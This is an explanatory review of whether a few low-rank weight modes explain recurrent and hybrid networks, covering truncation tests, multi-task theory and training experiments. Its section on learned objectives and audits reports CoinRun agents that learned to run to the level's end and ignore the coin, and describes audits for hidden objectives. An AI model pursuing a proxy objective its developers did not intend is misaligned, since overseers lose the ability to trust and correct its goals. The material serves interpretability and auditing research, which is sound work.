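# Do a few modes still explain large recurrent and hybrid AI models? Evidence from small networks to model audits

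## What a mode is, and why scale matters

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Neuroscientists use small ones as models of brain circuits, and engineers have used larger ones to handle text and to control game-playing agents. Some current language models also combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which access earlier words directly. Training sets the strengths of a network's connections automatically, so its designers can build a network that works without knowing how it works. One way to find out is to split the large table of connection strengths into simple parts, called modes, and check whether a few of them account for what the network does. This has often worked for small networks trained on one simple task. Whether it still works for larger ones matters to anyone who wants to inspect an AI system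 for aims its developers never meant to give it.

### The network and its weights

A recurrent network consists of units, each holding one number. The list of those numbers at step t is the hidden state, h_t. In the simplest design, which Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used for an agent that learns to find a reward on a virtual track, one rule produces each state from the last:

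h_t = f(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

The vector x_t is the input at step t (for the agent, chiefly its own speed), U holds the input weights, and f is a simple function that acts on each unit separately. In this study, f replaces negative numbers with zero. W is the recurrent weight matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. Another set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden state into an action or a prediction. The main agent in the study has 512 units, so W has 262,144 entries, too many for a person to read one by one.

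Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of much simpler ones:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a mode and has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single column. The left singular vectors u have length one and are at right angles to each other, as are the right singular vectors v. The singular values s are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. When W acts on a hidden state, the dot product of that state with v measures how strongly the pattern v is present. Multiplying this number by s gives the amount of the pattern u that enters the next state.

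Two units are enough to see this at work. Suppose unit 1 keeps 0.3 of its value from one step to the next, while unit 2 keeps 0.5 of its own value and also receives 0.4 of unit 1's. Then

```
W = | 0.3  0.0 |  =  | 0.15  0.15 |  +  |  0.15  -0.15 |
    | 0.4  0.5 |     | 0.45  0.45 |     | -0.05   0.05 |
```

The two terms can be found from the product of W's transpose and W, which has 0.25 on its diagonal and 0.20 off it. Its eigenvalues are 0.45 and 0.05, and their square roots, about 0.67 and 0.22, are the singular values. The right vectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and multiplying them by W gives the directions of the left vectors, (1, 3) and (3, −1). The stronger mode therefore responds to the sum of the two units and mostly drives unit 2, while the weaker one responds to their difference and mostly drives unit 1. The stronger mode accounts for 90% of the sum of W's squared entries,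 and no other rank-one matrix has a smaller sum of squared differences from W.

### Three things that share the name

The idea comes from physics. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) recounts how physicists describe complicated motion through patterns in which many degrees of freedom move together. Research on recurrent networks uses the word for several different things. Here, *mode* without a qualifier means a rank-one component of a weight matrix, as above.

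A *dynamical mode* is a property of the whole update rule. To find one, an analyst looks for a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, and replaces the update near that point with its best linear approximation, the Jacobian matrix J. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor per step. A displacement of size b along the eigenvector therefore has size λᵗb after t steps, so it shrinks toward zero when |λ| is below 1 and grows when |λ| is above 1 (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*). Complex eigenvalues produce oscillation. Eigenvectors need not be at right angles, and when they overlap, one input excites several of them together (Tiberi, Dahmen and Helias, 2023, *Hidden Connectivity Structures Control Collective Network Dynamics*). Because J depends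 on the fixed point, a network with a single set of modes can have many sets of dynamical modes. With the function f that Hawes and Nolan used, J is W with the rows of the silent units set to zero.

An *activity component* is a direction found by applying principal component analysis to recorded hidden states. The first component is the direction along which the states varied most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions reflect the input as well as the weights. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) shows this for random networks with one added rank-one component. Under a constant input, the average activity and the two leading activity components lie in the plane spanned by the rank-one component's output pattern and the input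 pattern.

The two-unit network shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose f is the identity, so that the fixed point is zero and J equals W, and one unit receives new random input at every step. The angles below are measured from the axis of unit 1.

| | Depends on | Leading direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode (left vector) | W | (0.32, 0.95) | 72° |
| Dynamical mode (slowest) | linearised update | (0, 1) | 90° |
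| Activity component, input to unit 1 | W and input | (0.98, 0.19) | 11° |
| Activity component, input to unit 2 | W and input | (0, 1) | 90° |

With input to unit 1, the leading activity component carries about 80% of the variance but lies 61 degrees from the direction that the strongest mode drives. Moving the input to unit 2 turns that component by 79 degrees, even though the weights stay the same. In larger networks the directions sometimes do line up. Hawes and Nolan found that the top two left singular vectors of their agent's weights closely matched its top two activity components. That match is a finding about their agent and does not follow from the definitions.

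Variance is also an unreliable guide to importance. The sixth activity component in the same agent explained only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it at zero cut performance by 93% on trials without a visible cue. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* notes that activity may come from ongoing computations with no immediate bearing on behaviour, so a component that explains much of the variance may have little to do with the output.

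### What the network has, and what training added

A trained matrix W is the sum of its initial weights W₀ and the weight change ΔW, so W = W₀ + ΔW. Suppose the two units started out with only their own persistence, 0.3 and 0.5, and training added the connection of 0.4. Then ΔW has a single nonzero entry and a single mode, which carries activity from unit 1 to unit 2. Both modes of W differ from this one because each blends the new connection with the initial weights. The eigenvalues are 0.3 and 0.5 both before and after training, so an analyst who looked only at rates of decay would miss the change.

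In practice W₀ is usually random and large. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained networks on three tasks from neuroscience: remembering the signs of recent pulses, judging whichever of two noisy signals a context cue marked as relevant, and comparing two pulses across a delay. The overall size of W₀, measured across all its entries, grows with the square root of the number of units, while the size of ΔW did not grow. The random part therefore increasingly outweighs the learned part in larger networks, although a strong learned mode can still be stronger than any of the random modes.

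Only the modes of ΔW isolate what training added, but they do not work on their own. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of the initial weights W₀ and left ΔW unchanged, performance fell sharply unless the initial weights were very weak, because training had fitted ΔW to the particular random matrix it started from.

### Truncation tests

Researchers usually check a few-mode account with a truncation test. They keep the k strongest modes, discard the rest, run the network and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Schuessler and colleagues truncated ΔW and kept W₀ whole. They needed between 2 and 10 modes, depending on the task and the strength of the initial weights, to bring the error below 5% of its value before training. Hawes and Nolan truncated W itself. Their agent earned more than 75% of the reward with 5 of the 512 modes, but needed at least 224 to earn more than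 99%.

These figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Truncating W removes most of the initial weights along with the weaker learned structure, so some of the 224 modes may be needed only because the rest of the network adapted to them during training. The performance cut-off matters at least as much. The same agent on the same task needs 5 modes for rough competence and 224 for near-perfect performance.

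The two-unit network also shows why the test has to measure behaviour and not weights. Suppose we keep only the stronger mode, which accounts for 90% of the sum of squared entries, and start with all the activity in unit 2. After ten steps, unit 2 has more than four times the activity it would have under the full matrix. Unit 1 has also become active, although unit 2 has no influence on it in the full matrix.

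A failed truncation test is evidence against the strongest modes as an explanation, but weaker evidence against explanations based on a few directions in general. The test adds modes in order of singular value, which may not match how much each direction matters for the task. *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* reports that networks whose weights look high-dimensional still contain a functionally relevant low-dimensional subspace of weights.

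### Learned objectives and audits

A system's learned objective is the outcome its behaviour is organised to bring about, which may differ from the one its training was meant to instil. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to increase a numerical reward. The agent started at the left of each level and earned 10 points only for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far right during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

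This is hard to see from its score. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues treat the objective as something to infer from behaviour. Given a trajectory τ, the probability of a candidate objective R is proportional to P(τ | R) × P(R), where P(τ | R) is how well R predicts the trajectory and P(R) is how plausible R was beforehand. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same trajectories, so watching the agent there cannot distinguish them. "Run to the tall wall" fits as well, and the team needed further experiments to favour running right over running to the wall. They also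 found that the part of the system that chooses moves and the part that estimates future reward had learned different proxies for the coin, so a trained system need not contain one objective in one place.

Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. However, this remedy depends on someone thinking to vary the coin's position. The agents trained by Langosco and colleagues were also feedforward networks, with no memory from step to step, so CoinRun illustrates the concept but provides no evidence about recurrent modes.

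An audit examines a trained model for behaviours or objectives that its developers did not intend or disclose. In some audits, researchers only question the model or watch it act. In others, they examine its internals, and modes would be useful there if they pointed to an objective before anyone had guessed which test would reveal it. To score auditing methods, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know, so *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates methods on such models.

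### What survival at scale would mean

A few-mode account holds in a large network only if a few modes suffice for the behaviour. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes networks in which the number of modes stays fixed as the network grows from those in which it grows in proportion to the number of units, which the paper calls extensive rank. Five modes in a network of 500 units fit either case. At 50,000 units, the first case still gives five modes and the second gives 500, so a test at one size cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper also examines the wiring of 18,028 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. By the paper's measure, the effective number of components is 0.18 of the number of neurons, against 0.5 for random wiring. The fly's wiring is therefore more concentrated than random wiring, but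 it still has more than 3,000 effective components.

The same few modes must also suffice on unfamiliar inputs. When Hawes and Nolan halved the typical speeds that their agent had met in training, a version of the agent rebuilt from its first 128 modes earned no reward on trials without a cue. This is probably the most important of the three requirements for an auditor. Two objectives that agree throughout training lead to different behavior only on inputs that training did not cover, so a truncated network can match the full network perfectly on every training level and still lack whatever makes the full network pursue the coin or the end of the level.

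Finally, a person must be able to say what each mode does, in terms that could be proved wrong. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) met this standard for a small problem in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. Their networks judged whether a review was favourable. In the main example, two or three activity components held about 90% of the variance, and the slowest dynamical mode kept its content for around 1,000 words, compared with an average review length of about 175. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along a line, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it, so the network was keeping a running tally. The team based this account on dynamical modes and activity components, without decomposing the weights, and they allow that other modes probably contribute.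 But they tested four predictions from it, including that the fixed points would form a line matching the readout and that the state would stay put when no input arrived.

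## Theory: from a few modes to many tasks in one network

Researchers looked inside the sentiment networks and found that they were simple. Theorists usually start instead with a weight matrix made of a few rank-one components and derive what the network must do. This works very well for a single task, but problems arise when one matrix has to hold many tasks.

### From many units to a few latent variables

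Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied networks that run in continuous time. The state h_i of unit i leaks toward zero with a time constant τ, while the outputs of the other units push it up or down:

τ dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j W_ij f(h_j) + I_i

Here f is an S-shaped function that levels off for large positive or negative values, and I_i is external input. Suppose that there is no external input and that W consists of R rank-one terms and nothing else, where N is the number of units:

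W = (m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ + … + m_R n_Rᵀ) / N

Each m and each n is a vector with one number per unit. With a single term, m and n point along the left and right singular vectors. With several terms they need not, because the m vectors may not be at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the n vectors.

Now multiply W by the outputs f(h). The first term gives the pattern m₁ times a single number, n₁·f(h)/N, and the other terms do the same with their own patterns. Whatever the N outputs are, then, the recurrent input is a mixture of the R patterns m₁ to m_R. Any part of the state that lies outside those patterns receives no recurrent input and simply leaks away. If τ is 10 ms, less than 1% of it is left after 50 ms. From then on the state has the form h = k₁m₁ + … + k_R m_R, and substituting this into the first equation gives

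τ dk_r/dt = −k_r + n_r · f(k₁m₁ + … + k_R m_R) / N

This gives R equations in R unknowns, the k's, which are the network's latent variables. A rank-2 network of 1,000 units has a million weights, but after a brief transient two numbers describe its whole state.

### How long a latent variable lasts

The simplest case has one component and no nonlinearity, so f(h) = h. The equation becomes

τ dk/dt = −k + (n·m/N) k = −(1 − n·m/N) k

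The overlap n·m/N determines how slowly the latent variable decays. Each unit's leak removes activity at a rate of 1/τ, and with an overlap of 0.95 the recurrent loop puts 95% of it back. The latent variable then decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − 0.95). For τ = 10 ms, this is 200 ms, twenty times the time constant of a unit on its own. Small changes in the overlap have a large effect, since 0.90 gives 100 ms and 0.99 gives one second.

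The overlap is the eigenvalue of this one-component W, whereas the singular value is the length of m times the length of n, divided by N. If the entries of both lists have a typical size of about 1, the singular value is about 1 whether the overlap is 0.95 or zero. Yet the network holds its activity for 200 ms when the overlap is 0.95 and for only about 10 ms when it is zero. An analyst who ranked modes by singular value would rate the two networks equally.

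If the overlap exceeds 1, k would grow without limit under the linear equation, but the flattening of f stops it. The network then settles at one of two equal and opposite levels of k. Such a network is bistable and can store a yes-or-no answer. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic showed that a component with no overlap between m and n does not affect spontaneous activity, but produces activity along m when an input pattern overlaps with n.

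The two theorists also added a random matrix of strength g to the structured part. With the random matrix alone, activity dies out when g is below 1. When g is above 1, activity is chaotic: it never settles, and tiny differences in the starting state grow. When structure is present, the random part scatters the inputs to individual units, which pushes more units onto the flat parts of f and weakens k. If the random part is strong enough, it also produces chaos. When the two parts are of similar strength, the average activity still lines up along m while single units fluctuate around it, so a one-mode account can describe the population correctly but predict individual units poorly.

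The two theorists hand-designed rank-two networks that could weigh evidence from one of two streams, with a context signal determining which one. Theory therefore gives good reason to expect that a few components are enough for a single task.

### Putting many tasks into one matrix

A Hopfield network, the classical model of associative memory, adds together one rank-one term for each item it stores. *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection* (Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar, 2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks. eLife published the paper in September 2026 as a preprint with its reviews, before any revision. The journal's editors call the study valuable and its evidence solid.

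The weight matrix is a sum over P tasks, each with R components of its own:

W = Σ_μ D_μ (m_μ1 n_μ1ᵀ + … + m_μR n_μRᵀ)

D_μ is the strength of task μ. The vectors have a length of about one, so the division by N is no longer needed. Their entries are Gaussian random numbers, which are independent between tasks but may be correlated within a task. The R × R table A_μ lists the overlaps between the n's and m's of task μ. A "task" here is only a pattern of activity that the network sustains by itself, with no input or output, such as a steady oscillation or a pair of stable states.

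Gaussian entries make the sum tractable. For Gaussian numbers, the average of n times f(h) equals the covariance of n and h times the average slope of f. When there are only a few tasks, the equation for each one therefore shrinks to

τ dk_μr/dt = −k_μr + G D_μ Σ_s A_μ,rs k_μs

where G is the slope of f averaged over all the units. This average slope is called the gain. The f in the model has slope 1 at zero and a lower slope on either side, which gives G = 1/√(1 + πV/2), where V is the variance of the states across units. Every active task adds to V. All the tasks therefore share one gain, and any task that becomes more active lowers it for the others.

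### Why one task suppresses the rest

Let S_μ be the largest real part among the eigenvalues of A_μ. Activity in task μ grows when G × D_μ × S_μ is above 1 and decays when it is below 1. In a quiet network G is 1, so activity begins to grow in every task with D_μ × S_μ above 1, and this growth lowers G.

Marschall and colleagues simulated two tasks, an oscillation and a pair of stable states, both with S = 0.8. In one run, the oscillation had a strength of 2 and the stable states a strength of 2.2. Multiplying each strength by S gives 1.6 and 1.76, so both tasks grow at first. Once G falls below 1/1.6 (0.625), the oscillation can no longer sustain itself, but the stable states keep growing until G reaches 1/1.76 (about 0.57). At that gain, the oscillation's factor is 1.6/1.76, about 0.91, and it fades with a time constant of 11τ, which would be 110 ms with the 10 ms units of the earlier example.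 When the oscillation had the larger strength, the outcome was reversed, and trajectories in the other task headed for one of the two stable states and then slid back to zero.

Theorists call this winner-take-all competition. The winner does not depend on where the activity starts, because only the products D_μ × S_μ matter. According to the appendix, even when all the strengths are nominally equal, random differences in the sampled weights always leave one task slightly stronger. Near-ties take a long time to resolve. If two products differ by 1%, the weaker task fades with a time constant of 100τ, or one second in the example, so the two look equally dominant for a while.

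Making the network larger does not reduce interference between the tasks, because they share units that have a limited range. In a linear network, tasks with orthogonal vectors would evolve independently, and random vectors in a large network are very nearly orthogonal.

The gain argument requires the slope of f to fall as activity rises. The first reviewer pointed out that some common choices of f do not meet this condition. A sigmoid that starts near zero output gets steeper before it flattens, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero never flattens. In the preprint's simulations, the same winner-take-all behaviour appeared with a shifted sigmoid and with a non-flattening function, but the non-flattening function needed extra inhibition between units to keep activity bounded. The effect is therefore not specific to one function, although the formula for G above is.

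### When there are too many tasks

So far we have assumed that the task vectors are orthogonal. But two random vectors of length one in a network of 1,000 units have an overlap of about 1/√1000, or 0.03, which is 0.001 when squared. Two tasks of rank 2 have four components, so the squares add up to a negligible 0.004. With 500 such tasks, there are 1,000 components and the squares add up to 1. In general, for P tasks of rank R in a network of N units, the sum is R × P/N before weighting by the task strengths. For a given rank, the sum depends on the ratio of tasks to units, so it doesn't shrink in a larger network with proportionally more tasks.

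Marschall and colleagues started with an oscillation task strong enough to dominate any other single task, then added more and more random tasks. The oscillation weakened gradually and then collapsed, at the same ratio P/N in networks of different sizes. Above that ratio, no task dominates, and the gain settles at a constant value instead of following any one task. Each task's latent variables then follow a linear equation driven by noise, which is the sum of all those small overlaps. A task built to oscillate still tends to oscillate, weakly and irregularly, and a bistable task drifts slowly along the line that used to connect its stable states. But a linear system cannot sustain a stable oscillation of fixed size or a choice between two states, so the network no longer performs these computations.

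The preprint calls these fluctuations chaotic and suggests that chaos can arise from learning many tasks, with no random background matrix. The second reviewer of *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection* did not accept the label, since irregular activity does not prove chaos. The usual evidence is a positive Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby trajectories separate, or correlations that decay to zero, and the preprint has neither. Where one task still dominates, the activity might be a stable cycle with chaotic excursions. The reviewer thought real chaos was quite possible for some task strengths.

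The same reviewer also doubted that the transition is new. The overall strength of the weights obeys

g² = (P/N) × R × (average of D²)

and g plays much the same role here as the strength of a purely random matrix. If every task has R = 2 and D = 2, then g² is 8 × P/N. It passes the classical threshold of 1 at one task for every eight units, although correlations within the tasks can shift the exact point. The number of tasks matters in this formula only because D stays fixed as tasks accumulate. If the strengths shrank to hold g constant, adding tasks would not cause the transition. This seems right, and it limits what the theory can tell us about trained networks. Training could well keep the total size of the weights in check. But the protection would have a price, because weaker components are also less able to sustain their own activity. With S = 0.8, a task whose strength fell below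 1.25 could not sustain itself even in a quiet network.

### Selecting a task

A network with fixed weights of this kind either performs the same task forever or performs none, so it is not much use for handling many tasks. One possible remedy is to adjust the strength D_μ, since the other two factors in the growth condition are G, which is common to all tasks, and S, which belongs to the task's internal structure.

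Suppose that no task is dominant, the gain has settled at 0.5, and every task has strength D = 2 and S = 0.8. The product of the gain, D and S is then 0.8, so all activity decays. If one task's D rises above 2.5, its product exceeds 1 and its activity grows until it determines the gain. In a network with 500 tasks of rank 2, this increase in D adds about 0.1% to the sum of squared weights. More generally, according to Marschall and colleagues, the change to each connection is of order 1/P, while the connections themselves are of order 1/√P.

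The change is small compared with the whole matrix, but not compared with the component. In the example the component grows by a quarter, and in the preprint's demonstration D increased from 2 to 4.25. The required increase is smaller when there are many fewer tasks than units, because the network is then close to the threshold for every task. The second reviewer considered this the most useful result, since it is hardly surprising that boosting a component selects it.

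As one task's strength increases, the network passes through three active states:

| | No task selected | Selected, with fluctuations | Selected, without fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variables of the boosted task | small and noisy | large, almost free of noise | large, almost free of noise |
| Single units | irregular, no clear tuning to any task | task activity mixed with noise | follow the task |
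| Dimension of activity | grows in proportion to N | somewhat above that of the task, whatever N is | set by the task |

In the middle state, single units are obviously noisy, but the noise averages out in the latent variables, so anyone who recorded only a few units would miss how orderly the task activity is.

The seemingly easier method of sending the network an input that matches the desired task failed in the simulations because of its effect on the gain, G. An input along one of the task's m vectors increases V, the variance of the states, which lowers G for every task, including the desired one. It does not change D or S. The input can drive activity along that pattern while it lasts, but it does not make the task's activity more self-sustaining.

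The first reviewer objected that the test covered only inputs along m. Low-rank theory predicts that the recurrent connections amplify an input along n, as Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found for a single component. In this model, an input along n could produce a larger response while it was on, but it would also increase V, and the strongest task would probably take over again once the input stopped. The reviewer's broader objection is harder to answer. Networks trained on many tasks do switch between them in response to inputs, and the useful directions may be neither m nor n.

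Other evidence also suggests that inputs can select a computation. *Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks* (2022) left the connections random and set the task rule through the mean and variance of a constant background input. Different settings put the network into different bistable regimes, each implementing a different two-way choice. Such an input changes the units' operating point. Marschall and colleagues suggest that context signals in trained networks might work similarly, perhaps by changing the gain of only some groups of units. The failure of aligned inputs should probably be read as a result about networks with one shared gain.

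It is also unclear what could adjust a single D_μ. Making a neuron more excitable scales all its connections, and in this model every neuron takes part in every task, so the change would affect the other tasks too. The first reviewer raised this objection to neuromodulation and short-term plasticity as mechanisms. In one arrangement that the preprint describes, each task's loop runs through its own small group of neurons in the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, so changing that group's gain changes only one component. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) compares changes in neurons' excitability with changes in synaptic strength as ways to fit many tasks into a network of limited size.

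### Counting components

Five hundred tasks of rank 2 require 1,000 components, which is the maximum rank of a matrix for 1,000 units. The ratio of tasks to units, P/N, is then one half. If it stays there as the network grows, the rank is extensive, meaning it grows in proportion to N, even though no single task needs more than two components. A few modes can therefore be enough to describe each task but not the whole matrix.

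A network can still work when its matrix is full. Marschall and colleagues mapped out the three states for networks with as many tasks as units, which means twice as many components as the matrix has dimensions. Raising one task's strength still selected it. The first reviewer also asked whether a shortage of independent directions caused the dominant oscillation to collapse, which the reviewer saw at about P/N = 1/4. Each rank-2 task uses four vectors, two m's and two n's, so a 1,000-unit network runs out of independent directions at 250 tasks, which is also P/N = 1/4. The shortage is probably not the whole cause, because the ratio at which a task loses dominance depends on that task's strength, and a shortage alone would always put it at 1/4.

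A crowded matrix also causes trouble for anyone who tries to recover the tasks by singular value decomposition. Clark and colleagues give the mathematics in what they call the random-mode model. It has the same form as a singular value decomposition, except that the theorist draws the vectors at random:

W = Σ_a D_a ℓ_a r_aᵀ, summed over M components

In the basic version, all the vectors are independent and the number of components M grows in proportion to N. Marschall and colleagues use the same kind of matrix, but with the components grouped into tasks and with overlaps inside each group.

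If the number of components M is small compared with the number of units N, random vectors are almost orthogonal and the decomposition roughly recovers the original components. For 10 components of strength 1 in a network of 1,000 units, the paper's formula gives singular values between 0.86 and 1.14. For 1,000 such components, it gives values between 0 and 2.6. The values vary this much even though the components are equally strong, because each singular vector now mixes many components.

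This matters for truncation tests. If the 500 tasks all had D equal to 2 except for one selected task at 2.5, the same formula would give singular values up to about 5.2, and the selected component would be hard to distinguish from the others. (Overlaps within tasks would change these numbers somewhat.) Discarding the weaker half of the singular modes would damage nearly all the tasks, rather than remove half and preserve the rest. A network could therefore fail a truncation test badly even if every task was two-dimensional, and an auditor who examined the singular modes one by one would see mixtures of tasks.

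### What sets the dimension of activity

Counting all M components equally would be misleading if some were much stronger than others. Clark and colleagues use an effective rank, expressed as a fraction of N:

effective rank = (M/N) × (average of D²)² / (average of D⁴)

When all strengths are equal, the effective rank is M/N. Suppose instead that a network of 1,000 units has 1,000 components, of which 100 have strength 3 and 900 have strength 1. The average of D² is 1.8, the average of D⁴ is 9, and the effective rank is 0.36, so the network behaves as if it had about 360 components of equal strength.

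The effective rank differs from the same measure applied to singular values, which gave 0.18 for the fruit fly's wiring. The paper's formula linking the two converts 0.18 to an effective rank of about 0.28, or some 5,000 components. This figure is rough because the formula treats the left and right vectors as independent, and in the fly they are not.

The main result of the random-mode model is that the dimension of activity depends on only two properties of the weights, their variance and their effective rank, even though the units are nonlinear. This dimension is roughly the number of independent directions that the network's activity explores to a significant extent. The average time course of single-unit fluctuations depends only on the variance. Two networks with equal variance but very different effective ranks would therefore look the same in recordings of one unit at a time, even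 though the dimension of their joint activity could differ greatly.

However, we cannot always infer a network's connectivity from the dimension of its activity. Marschall and colleagues describe two ways activity can be high-dimensional. The network may be in the state where no task is selected, or it may run through many tasks in turn, each with low-dimensional activity in its own directions. In the second case, the total dimension approaches the number of tasks visited times the dimension of each, so 150 tasks with two dimensions each would give about 300. An analyst who pooled a long recording would then report hundreds of activity components, although two were enough to describe the activity at any given moment.

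The preprint proposes to tell the two cases apart by how dimension grows with recording time. It should climb quickly and level off when no task is selected, and climb more slowly when the network switches between tasks. In the simulation, the network spent 80 time constants on each randomly chosen task, with a short break in between. The second reviewer considered this test the most valuable idea in the preprint. The first was more sceptical, because the speed of the climb depends on how long each task lasts and there is no clear way to decide which case a single measured curve belongs to. This reviewer suggested behaviour as a better guide, since it should show when the network switches tasks.

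The theory for dimension is also less complete than the rest. In the state with no task selected, the predictions fitted the simulations poorly when the overlaps within tasks were even modestly strong. The equations for a selected task have no general closed-form solution, and the paper does not use its general numerical method because that method takes too much computation. The results for selected tasks come from a special family of oscillating tasks for which the mathematics simplifies. For this reason, the second reviewer thought the main text should state more clearly how far its "analytical theory" relies on numerical solutions.

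### How far the assumptions reach

The rule that only one task can be active assumes Gaussian vectors, which make all the units statistically alike, so the tasks share a single gain. If the units fall into several populations with different statistics, each population can have its own gain, and two tasks can stay active together. The preprint's trivial example is two unconnected networks treated as one. Less trivial cases, in which the populations overlap and interact, also exist, but the preprint leaves them to future work. Strict competition should not be expected in a network whose training has produced specialised groups of units.

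The assumption that tasks share nothing has a larger effect on the count of components. If 500 tasks were different combinations of 20 subtasks, each of rank 2, the matrix would need 40 components instead of 1,000. It could then stay low-rank as tasks were added, if the new tasks reused the old subtasks. Trained networks do reuse components to some extent. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) starts from shared structure and uses one system to infer the current context from how a family of tasks is composed. Marschall and colleagues acknowledge the issue and define a task as a minimal computational step, so one behavioural experiment might involve several. On that definition, P counts distinct steps, and the number of things a network can do might be far larger. Nobody knows how many distinct steps there are for a large AI model.

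The tasks in the theory also run by themselves and settle into a steady pattern, whereas most real tasks consist of a series of brief responses to changing inputs. The first reviewer noted that one task takes time to suppress another, so a short task might end before any rival had grown enough to interfere. In the two-task example, the weaker task faded with a time constant of 11τ, so the competition would hardly affect a computation that needed only 3τ or 4τ. The reviewer also pointed to networks that produce outputs for several tasks at once, each through its own readout. One could describe such a network as running a single high-dimensional task, and could then infer little from the limit of one dominant task about how many useful things the network can do.

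Finally, these weights were constructed rather than trained. Gradient descent tends to produce low-rank changes in small networks, so a sum of low-rank components is a reasonable guess for trained weights. But the theory draws each task's vectors independently of the others, whereas training fits every change to the existing weights, as the shuffling test by Schuessler and colleagues showed. Training could therefore reduce the overlaps between tasks, and a network could then hold more tasks before they interfere than the random case allows. Training could also leave overlaps that do no harm on the training data, and an analyst would then have to find out what effect they have on other data.

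## Experiments on small networks trained on one task

Ordinary training starts from random weights and can change every connection, so it need not produce the low-rank matrices that theorists build by hand. Schuessler and colleagues tested whether it does.

### Training without constraints

They trained networks of 256 units on the three neuroscience tasks described earlier, using gradient descent to adjust all the recurrent, input and output weights. They chose 256 units because larger networks learned in much the same way.

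The simplest case is a network that starts with no recurrent connections, so W and ΔW are the same matrix. After training, the team truncated ΔW and measured the loss (the squared error that training reduces) on 512 new trials.

| Task | Inputs | Outputs | Modes needed for a loss near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering pulses | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Judging by context | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Comparing pulses | 1 | 2 | 6 |

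A few modes are therefore enough for each task. The comparison task needs the most modes even though it has the fewest channels, so the number of modes doesn't depend only on the number of channels. It may need more because the network must hold a graded amount through a delay and then compare it with another. Schuessler and colleagues note that the field lacks a measure of a task's dimension that would predict the rank. The new trials came from the same distribution as the training trials, so the test covers only what the networks had learned to do.

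The team then added random initial connections of strength g. Learning became faster and smoother as g increased, until g was so large that activity turned chaotic and learning slowed again. ΔW became smaller, but its rank stayed low. The number of modes needed to bring the loss below 5% of its starting value rose with g in the pulse-memory task and changed less in the other two.

### Why a simple task gives a low-rank change

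To explain this, the team analysed a linear network with one input and one output. A constant input enters through the vector m, a readout vector w produces the output z, and training changes only W until z reaches a target ẑ. After a long trial the network settles, and

z = wᵀ(I − W)⁻¹m

where I is the identity matrix. When the connections are weak enough, (I − W)⁻¹ equals I + W + W² + …, so it adds up the direct effect of the input and its effects after one, two or more passes through the recurrent connections.

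At every moment of training, gradient descent changes W in proportion to

(ẑ − z) p qᵀ, with p = (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹w and q = (I − W)⁻¹m

The vector q is the settled activity of the network, and p measures how much a small push to each unit would change the output. Each update is one column times one row, so it has rank one. But the sum of many such updates can have a high rank if p and q keep changing direction during training.

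In a network that starts with no recurrent connections, p and q cannot turn far. p starts as w and q as m, and both remain mixtures of these two vectors, so ΔW has rank at most two. The second mode stays small because early in training it grows in proportion to the cube of training time, while the first grows in proportion to training time. Solving the equations gives final singular values of about 0.43 and 0.006 for a target of 0.5, and about 0.85 and 0.05 for a target of 2.

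Random initial weights W₀ remove the limit of two because the vectors p and q can then also contain W₀m, W₀ᵀw and further products, which add many more directions. The first update is still rank one, and the second mode still grows with the cube of training time. ΔW stays close to rank one because the output reaches its target before other modes have time to grow. They might grow more in a task that took longer to learn.

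The same calculation explains the faster learning. Passing w and m through the random connections makes both vectors longer, which to a first approximation speeds up training by a factor of 1/(1 − g²)². For g = 0.6, training is about 2.4 times faster, and ΔW ends at 64% of the size it would have had without initial connections. Shuffling W₀ does so much harm because it removes this amplification, so the output reaches only about 41% of its target.

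The initial weights can also supply directions that the task lacks. In one example, the team tried to train a linear network to produce a cosine wave. An oscillation needs at least two directions, but the input and readout used the same vector. Training failed without initial connections but succeeded, apart from a slight instability, when g was 0.4 or 0.8.

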